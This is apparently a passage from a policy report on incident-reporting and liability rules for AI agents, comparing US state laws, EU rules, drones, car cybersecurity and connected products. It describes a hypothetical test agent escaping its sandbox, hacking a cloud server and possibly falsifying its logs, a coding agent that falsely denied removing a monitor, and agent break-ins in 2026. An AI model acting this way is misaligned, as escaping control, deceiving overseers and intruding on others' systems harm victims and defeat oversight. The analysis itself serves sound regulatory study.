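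The security duty mainly protects the model from outsiders, for example against theft of its weights. The broader duty to reduce systemic risks covers harm the model could do to others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show how they comply, adds reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

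A high-risk system is one used for a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or managing a power grid, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. Developers must protect these systems against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead them, and must build in automatic logging. They normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but less time if it involves a death or damage to infrastructure.

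Business users of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An employer would therefore have these duties for an agent that rejects job applicants, but not for one that buys paper. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

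NIS2 covers AI agents as part of an organisation's computer systems, though it doesn't mention them by name. It applies to sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing, generally to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. A hospital that connects an agent to its patient records must manage the resulting risks, including those from the agent's supplier. If a hijacked agent shuts down the appointment system, the hospital must warn its national authority within 24 hours, give a fuller report within 72 hours and normally send a final one within a month of the second report. AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer may be covered if it also sells cloud services.

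### One break-in under all the rules

Suppose that in September 2028, when all these rules apply, a large developer tests how well an agent can hack. The agent is supposed to attack a mock target, but it escapes the test environment, uses a password it has found to enter a European cloud company's server, and copies 300 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the cloud company spends $40,000 on repairs.

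California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and so did the May version of the Illinois bill. The facts fit them badly:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury. Here nobody touched the weights and nobody was hurt.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage is 25,000 times below the $1 billion threshold.
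- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. The developer did lose control, but again without injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The last definition requires no injury, so whether it covers this case depends on how the agent got out. If the agent simply found an open connection, it deceived nobody, but the developer might have to report the incident if the agent falsified its activity log to hide its route. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the incident showed an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the laws provide no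 scale for measuring that increase.

Some less damaging events also meet the definition more easily than a break-in does. For example, the OpenAI coding agent that falsely denied removing a monitor deceived its developer outside a test, although it affected no other company. All three laws limit mandatory reports to frontier models, so if an agent runs on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer does not have to report anything the agent does.

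The developer could still face a penalty for breaking its own framework. If it had promised to keep test agents off the internet and failed, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million without showing that a critical safety incident had occurred.

Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Copying 300 people's records could be such a breach, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The five-day deadline in the code of practice suggests that its drafters expected reports of serious cyberattacks. It is uncertain whether an incident involving an unreleased model must be reported, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while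 the Commission's guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties throughout a model's life.

Intrusion law depends on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. An AI agent cannot be prosecuted, and the developer's staff intended it to enter only the mock target. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity, a court might well treat the agent as the developer's tool, but that would establish only that the access was the developer's, not that it was intentional. The case for prosecution would be much stronger if the staff noticed the real target and let the agent continue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

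| Source | Do the facts fit? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 practices | Yes, this is a control incident | Stop the agent, keep evidence, repair containment, then tell the cloud company, the government and the public; all voluntary |
| SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | If so, report within 15 days; otherwise a penalty only for other breaches, such as of the framework |
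| RAISE Act | The same test | If so, report within 72 hours; otherwise as in California |
| SB 315 | The same test, if the signed act kept the May wording | If so, report within 72 hours; the yearly audit might also uncover a broken framework |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Arguable, and more doubtful for an unreleased model | If so, report to the AI Office, within five days for code signatories |
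| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use | Nothing |
| NIS2 | Yes, for the cloud company | The cloud company warns its authority within 24 hours |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorisation, but probably no intent | No duty to report; little prospect of a conviction |

NIS2 applies because an EU regulation on cloud providers treats a compromise of customer data as significant if the provider suspects a malicious act. Even if no malicious person was behind the agent, the cloud company would have strong reason to suspect one. So the company, as the victim, must report within a day, while the developer may not have to report at all. None of the laws in the table requires the developer to tell the victim, although practice 8 recommends it.

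### Enforcement since the summer

Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In their letter, they argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others (quoted in City & State PA, 2026).

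California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October. Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, so the problem went well beyond the few victims named in July.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every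 major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. The two general laws fit the facts better than hacking law or SB 53's definition of an incident. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which could help it show a nuisance but would not prove that anyone intended a break-in.

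California and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. California writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's published account is that its own security monitoring discovered the attack. The difference matters because California is accusing OpenAI of poor monitoring.

The summer's incidents do not appear to have led to any fine or final court order in the United States or the EU so far. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August, after most of the break-ins. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but not over agents breaking into computers.

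Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer reported a summer incident under SB 53, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state will publish anonymised, combined information about the reports each year starting in 2027, and New York will start in 2028.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several responses since July, but none appears to have become law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

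The first bill, unveiled two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Depending on its wording, their bill could fill the gap that the intent requirement leaves in hacking law.

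A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board with the power to subpoena witnesses and a staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board would also study near-misses, but would not assign fault or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in a similar way. People may speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to punish them, though a victim would still have to go to court for compensation.

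The board would review agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. In the test case, it might have no power to examine the break-in unless the cloud company served federal or critical infrastructure customers. An earlier federal Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, could not issue subpoenas, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 18 November 2026) reports on the proposal and on plans for safeguards on the government's own agents. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a broader AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

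The White House has so far preferred cooperation with the industry. In late September OpenAI and other developers accepted a non-binding framework that includes stronger internal oversight and independent audits. President Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA has no visible role in the task force.

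### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. IAPP describes a White House order from late 2025 that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. The order could not repeal a state law on its own, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override one. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission asked whether its existing powers allowed it to override state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

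Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a developer can't sensibly follow 50 different state rules. That concern is reasonable in general but weaker for these three laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard. For example, a developer that reports within 72 hours in every state will also meet California's 15-day limit.

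California and New York may also accept reports made under a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of those required by state law, if the federal reporting requirements are at least equivalent. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it then fails to follow the federal text. In principle, even voluntary federal guidance could become binding as a result, though the October practices would probably need firm deadlines first.

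### Whether to bind developers now

Johnson reports that AI companies largely control the investigation and public reporting of their own incidents, even when they invite outside evaluators. Markey and other critics object that these companies have financial and legal reasons to withhold information. The Australian case supports their objection. OpenAI's agents broke into a government statistics portal in June, and the company learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. By his account, the company took at least ten days to report the breach after learning of it.

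California's legislature similarly justified SB 53 by saying that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently or in enough detail. A shared legal definition of an incident would also make developers' reports comparable.

Opponents can cite SB 53 as evidence that lawmakers acted too early. Lawmakers listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, but their definition of a critical safety incident probably misses an ordinary break-in by an escaped agent. The law requires a state department to review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but not that of a critical safety incident.

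All three laws also risk creating a perverse incentive. Because states can punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious legal department may promise as little as possible. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers keep their promises, but this will not make the promises more demanding.

A low reporting threshold could also overwhelm the authorities. If every scan counted, one test run like that of Anthropic's research model could produce thousands of reports. Lawmakers could set a threshold between counting every scan and waiting for someone to get hurt. OpenAI sent its notices where a model had bypassed an outsider's security controls, might have impaired an online service or had otherwise harmed a third party's website or service. An authority could handle 100 such reports in a few months.

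OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out if anything supports a general rule, since a reporting duty, unlike a lawsuit, would apply to all companies. A duty to report break-ins would be the natural place to start. New York may be able to act first, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements without another law.

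## Enforcement in drones, road vehicles and connected products

Few binding rules on AI agents have been in force long enough to show results. Regulators have more experience with drones, cars and connected household devices, and in each field they can compare current results with those from an earlier period of voluntary advice or lax enforcement.

### What Remote ID broadcasts

Since 16 September 2023 most drones flown in the United States have had to broadcast their identity and position, under a system called Remote ID. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held off enforcement until 16 March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters for older drones were scarce. eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, the online text of the rule, sets out what the person flying the drone must do. For a new delivery drone, the system works like this:

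1. The delivery firm registers the drone with the FAA and gives its serial number.
2. From take-off to shutdown, the drone broadcasts a message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth at least once a second. The message contains an identifier, the time, the drone's position, altitude and speed, the position of the control station, and whether there is an emergency.
3. Anyone in range can receive the message on a compatible phone. Only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, and it can share the match with police and security agencies.
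4. If the broadcast stops in flight, the pilot has to land as soon as practicable.

Owners can fit an older drone with a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. A drone with no broadcast equipment may fly only within the pilot's sight, inside areas the FAA has recognised for this purpose. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt.

The broadcast position of the control station must be accurate to within 100 feet, so a police officer or an angry neighbour who receives it can usually walk over to the pilot. The message doesn't include the drone's cargo or purpose, and a hijacked drone may keep broadcasting correct details. The rule doesn't require a cryptographic signature, so a receiver can't be sure that a message is genuine.

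### Drones that stay silent

A Remote ID receiver picks up only drones that broadcast. If it shows nothing over an airport, there may still be a drone there with its transmitter switched off. Finding that drone requires other equipment, such as radar, cameras or microphones. Remote ID still helps, because a drone that appears on radar but isn't broadcasting stands out from the legal traffic.

Receivers can also pick up a drone's broadcast only within a limited range. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FAA, estimates this range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. A drone flying at 40 mph covers three nautical miles in about five minutes, which leaves little time to respond. The United States also has no network that combines the signals from different receivers, and a broadcast that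 no receiver picks up leaves no record.

Wallace and colleagues obtained FAA figures for April 2025, which show Remote ID equipment in 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones, or about 40% of the two combined. Because the figures count registrations rather than flights, they give a drone that never flies the same weight as one that flies daily, and they leave out unregistered drones. Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's website, reported a search of registrations for aircraft from four makers, in which 62% appeared not to comply. Very few owners whose drones lacked built-in Remote ID had added a module, and the lawyer suspects that many do not know they need one.

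Ground receivers can't supply the missing compliance rate because they detect only drones that broadcast. If 1,000 drones fly past a receiver and 400 are silent, it records only the other 600. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, makes this point about a follow-up study with 166 sensors at 64 locations. Among the flights those sensors detected in areas near airports where the FAA publishes altitude limits, 58% went above the limit. Some of these pilots may have had special permission, and ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the research group's own summary, calls the findings preliminary. Still, many pilots evidently don't mind breaking an altitude limit while broadcasting their identity and location.

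Drone operators may have had little reason to worry about Remote ID enforcement. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA has since built a tool for looking up registrations and showed police how to access it at a conference in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to finish an app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

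### Fines for drone pilots

The FAA can fine a drone operator up to $75,000 per violation. FAA (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency issued fines for 18 operations, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, and acted against the licences of eight pilots. That is about one fine for every 48,000 registrations. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire in April 2023, so it came at least 20 months after the flight. The examples include flights over crowds and near a Super Bowl stadium, but the FAA does not describe any of them as a Remote ID case.

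The FAA tightened its policy in 2026 to require legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. In April it added a quicker procedure for small cases, described in AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), an alert from an association of airport executives. First-time offenders who commit a minor violation can pay much less if they admit liability and settle quickly.

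Lower fines can deter more people if offenders are more likely to receive them. For example, a one in 10,000 chance of a $20,000 fine for an illegal flight has an expected cost of $2, while a one in 100 chance of a $500 fine has an expected cost of $5. Pilots are also more likely to know someone who has paid the smaller fine. The FAA has not yet published figures that would show whether its new procedure has this effect.

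### Who may stop a drone

Until December 2025 only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone in the United States. *Playbook or Rental?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that stadiums and other venues had asked for federal help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025, extended these powers to trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison officers. An interim rule of 1 July 2026 divides the powers into two levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Officers need one certificate to detect, track and confiscate drones and warn their pilots, and another, from the FBI's training centre, to disrupt, take over or destroy a drone in flight. At both levels, officers may use only equipment from federally approved lists. The Act does not let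 a warehouse owner bring down a drone overhead, so the owner still has to call the police.

Police also need permission to transmit, because jamming a drone's radio link can disrupt other people's communications. On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave qualifying agencies permission for 180 days, which ends in late December unless it is extended. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. It argues that Congress never exempted local police from the ban on wilful interference, and that the FCC should start with a closely monitored trial. The FCC took comments on the petitions for reconsideration until the end of September.

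The football World Cup was an early test of the new arrangements. The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) reports that the authorities detected nearly 1,600 drones in restricted airspace across the 11 US host cities and seized more than 700. FBI Director Kash Patel said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that "we took down over 700 drones". But "Ground Intercept Teams" made the seizures, and such a team can find the pilot and confiscate a drone after it lands, so the total doesn't show how many drones officers stopped in the air. The seizures show that enforcement can reach far more people when hundreds of officers are looking for drones than in an ordinary year.

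Legal powers also take time to become usable. CSIS notes that the interim rule arrived in the middle of the tournament. In October, 29 governors asked the federal government for more training so that their police could use the new powers (Walsh, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, 2026). On 9 November, the Department of Transportation announced a joint process for federal agencies to evaluate equipment and decide where they can use it without endangering other aircraft (Newsweek, *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats*, 2026).

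### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile phone connection while a Wired magazine reporter, who had agreed to the demonstration, drove it on a motorway near St Louis. The researchers turned up the radio and the fan, switched on the wipers and then cut the transmission, so the car slowed in traffic. Later, in an empty car park, they disabled the brakes.

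The researchers had told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about their work months earlier. The company released a software update on 16 July, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. Wired published its article on 21 July. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and arranged to send owners USB sticks with the update. The mobile network also blocked the connection the researchers had used. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries from such an attack.

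The Jeep recall was carried out under a law written for faults such as bad brakes and airbags. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and repair it free of charge, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the company refuses. Publicity probably explains why the company acted quickly, but recall law turned an optional download into a repair campaign that a regulator could check, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked.

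Recalls come after cars are on the road. Before sale, NHTSA relies on voluntary best practices, first issued in 2016 and updated in 2022. They advise manufacturers to assess risks, protect critical functions, keep logs, accept reports from researchers and plan for incidents. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity in general. A Commerce Department rule bans certain connected-car software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027. It restricts who may supply the software but does not require testing of how well a car resists attack.

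### Security as a condition of sale

In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs approval for a vehicle's cybersecurity before it can sell the vehicle. The regulation took effect in January 2021. The EU made it compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

The manufacturer first has to show an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning people and procedures for finding and treating risks during development, production and the years afterwards. The authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses the risks to each vehicle type, covering the threats listed in the regulation's annex, which include false satellite signals, tampered updates and abuse of access by its own staff. It has to protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test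 the protections.

The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment or testing is inadequate, or if the manufacturer has not supplied enough information. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles for attacks, keep data that investigators can use and report at least once a year. If the authority finds the reports or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its approval to sell the vehicles concerned.

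Much of this resembles NHTSA's advice, but a manufacturer that ignores it can keep selling cars in the United States until someone finds a dangerous flaw, while in the EU it cannot start selling them.

A component supplier cannot obtain this approval for itself. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains that the manufacturer must identify the risks its suppliers introduce and pass security requirements on to them. A similar rule for AI agents would stop a company from blaming a model it had bought elsewhere.

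The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no number of days, so an authority would have to judge whether the months Fiat Chrysler took were too long. The duties it imposes are meant to last until the last vehicle of a type is off the road, and many cars stay in use for more than a decade after production. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a request to a UN working group for guidance on which authority is responsible once production has ended.

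### Models that left the market

Manufacturers stopped selling some cars because of the rule, which was the clearest sign that it had force. Kaufmann (2024) reports in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* that Volkswagen withdrew the Up small car and the Transporter T6.1 van. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan, Boxster and Cayman in Europe, and Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to end production of older models. Mercedes-Benz said the rule had no effect on its range.

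Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the cars would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which would have cost too much. Porsche gave a similar reason, according to TimesLIVE (2024). Its petrol Macan and 718 series, which includes the Boxster and Cayman, predated the regulation, having launched in 2014 and 2016. Porsche was already planning electric successors, and Volkswagen had successors to the van on sale. The rule therefore shortened the lives of models that were due to end anyway, and it cost manufacturers less than the list of withdrawn cars suggests.

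Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reports that the petrol Macan remained on sale in Britain after sales ended in the EU.

These withdrawals show that manufacturers took the rule seriously, but not how much harder the remaining cars are to attack. To measure that, independent testers would have to attack comparable cars from before and after the rule, or compare cars sold in Europe with those sold in the United States.

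### From a British code to a British law

Britain first tried voluntary guidance for connected consumer products. In October 2018 the government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of devices such as cameras, speakers and doorbells. The top three were to avoid default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws and keep software updated.

Anyone can check whether a manufacturer follows the guideline on reporting flaws by looking at its website. The security company Copper Horse does this each year for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. It found a reporting policy at about 10% of manufacturers in 2018, 27% in 2022 and 24% in 2023. After five years of the code, about three-quarters of manufacturers still gave researchers no clear way to report a flaw.

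The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act made a version of the top three guidelines compulsory from 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer ship products with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Importers and shops have duties too. The regulator can order companies to stop selling a product or recall it, and can fine them up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

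In Copper Horse's 2024 count, the share of manufacturers with a reporting policy rose by about 12 percentage points in a year to about 36%, compared with an average rise of about three points a year under the code alone. The timing suggests that the law helped but doesn't prove it, because the sample changes from year to year and manufacturers were also preparing for new EU rules. The count also covers manufacturers worldwide, some of which may not sell in Britain, so the 64% without a policy were not necessarily all breaking British law.

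The law requires less than the code recommended. A manufacturer must say how long it will supply updates, but it can choose a short period. Parliament made only three of the code's 13 guidelines compulsory, all of them easy for an inspector to check. This makes enforcement cheaper, but a product can pass all three checks and still be easy to break into.

### The EU's rules for products and machines

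The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers industrial robots, autonomous vehicles in warehouses and other machines that could injure people.

| Rule | Main security duties | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| British product security law | No shared default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a stated update period | 29 April 2024 | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
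| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design; security updates, normally for at least five years; reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Reporting: 11 September 2026; the rest: 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Controls that withstand foreseeable attacks; evidence of changes to safety software | 20 January 2027 | Set by each member state |

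Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer will have to assess a product's security risks, list its software components and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The manufacturer will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Most manufacturers can judge for themselves whether their products comply, but some riskier products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

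The reporting duty has already begun, and it also covers products that were already on the market when it began. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. Cars are largely outside the Act because they have their own approval rules. Even if the Act had applied to the Jeep, the researchers' demonstration would probably not have triggered a report, because no malicious attacker had used the flaw.

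The Machinery Regulation addresses injuries more than data theft. A warehouse robot's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a dangerous situation. The robot must also record interventions in its safety software and keep a log of each uploaded version for five years after the upload. Investigators could use these records to find out whether someone had changed the software before an accident. Safety components that use machine learning and keep changing their behaviour need an outside assessment before sale.

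### What could apply to AI agents

Registration suits drones because each drone has a serial number and is in one place at a time. An operator can start 1,000 copies of an AI agent in minutes and delete them an hour later, so a government list of individual agents would be out of date immediately. A register of operators and the public keys used to verify their agents' signed requests would be more practical.

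Experience with Remote ID suggests that such a register would contain mainly well-behaved operators. Registration could still work better for agents than for drones, at least with services that are willing to turn unregistered agents away. A bank's software can reject any request without a registered signature, whereas an airport can't keep a drone out by refusing to recognise it when it doesn't broadcast its ID. Registration would not help much against an agent that uses a person's own login.

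Approval before sale is harder to transfer to AI agents. A car model can stay on sale for ten years with few changes to its electronics. Developers release new AI models every few months, and an operator can change what an agent does by connecting another tool. An authority that tested each version would always be behind. Certifying the developer's security process, as UN Regulation No. 155 does for vehicle manufacturers, would work better with frequent changes. The authority could still test samples and withdraw the certificate if the process failed.

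The Cyber Resilience Act will apply some of this to AI agents that companies sell as software. It generally covers online services only where a product depends on them, so a purchasing agent used only through a website may fall outside it. The Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Regulators will have to decide whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability that bars a product from sale or as a risk the manufacturer must reduce as far as it can.

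A duty to patch transfers best to agents that run on their developer's servers. Fiat Chrysler had to update 1.4 million separate vehicles, whereas the developer of a hosted agent can replace the model for every customer in a day and switch off the old one. Lawmakers could therefore reasonably set a short deadline. Where no full repair exists, they could require the developer to narrow the agent's permissions or add a filter, and to tell customers what risk remains.

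Enforcement works poorly once people can copy the software freely, as they did with the hacking program ARTEX. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't force anyone to install a better version. A duty to patch could still require the developer to publish a fix and a warning, as a car manufacturer does in a recall, but nobody would know who had the old copies.

Border controls are also less effective for software. The EU could keep new petrol Macans off its roads because a car has to be physically imported and registered before anyone may drive it there. A company in Calais can download an agent from a developer that has never dealt with a European authority. Lawmakers can still regulate the company and the banks, app stores and cloud services it uses. Duties on operators and these services are therefore likely to be easier to enforce than a requirement that foreign agents be approved.
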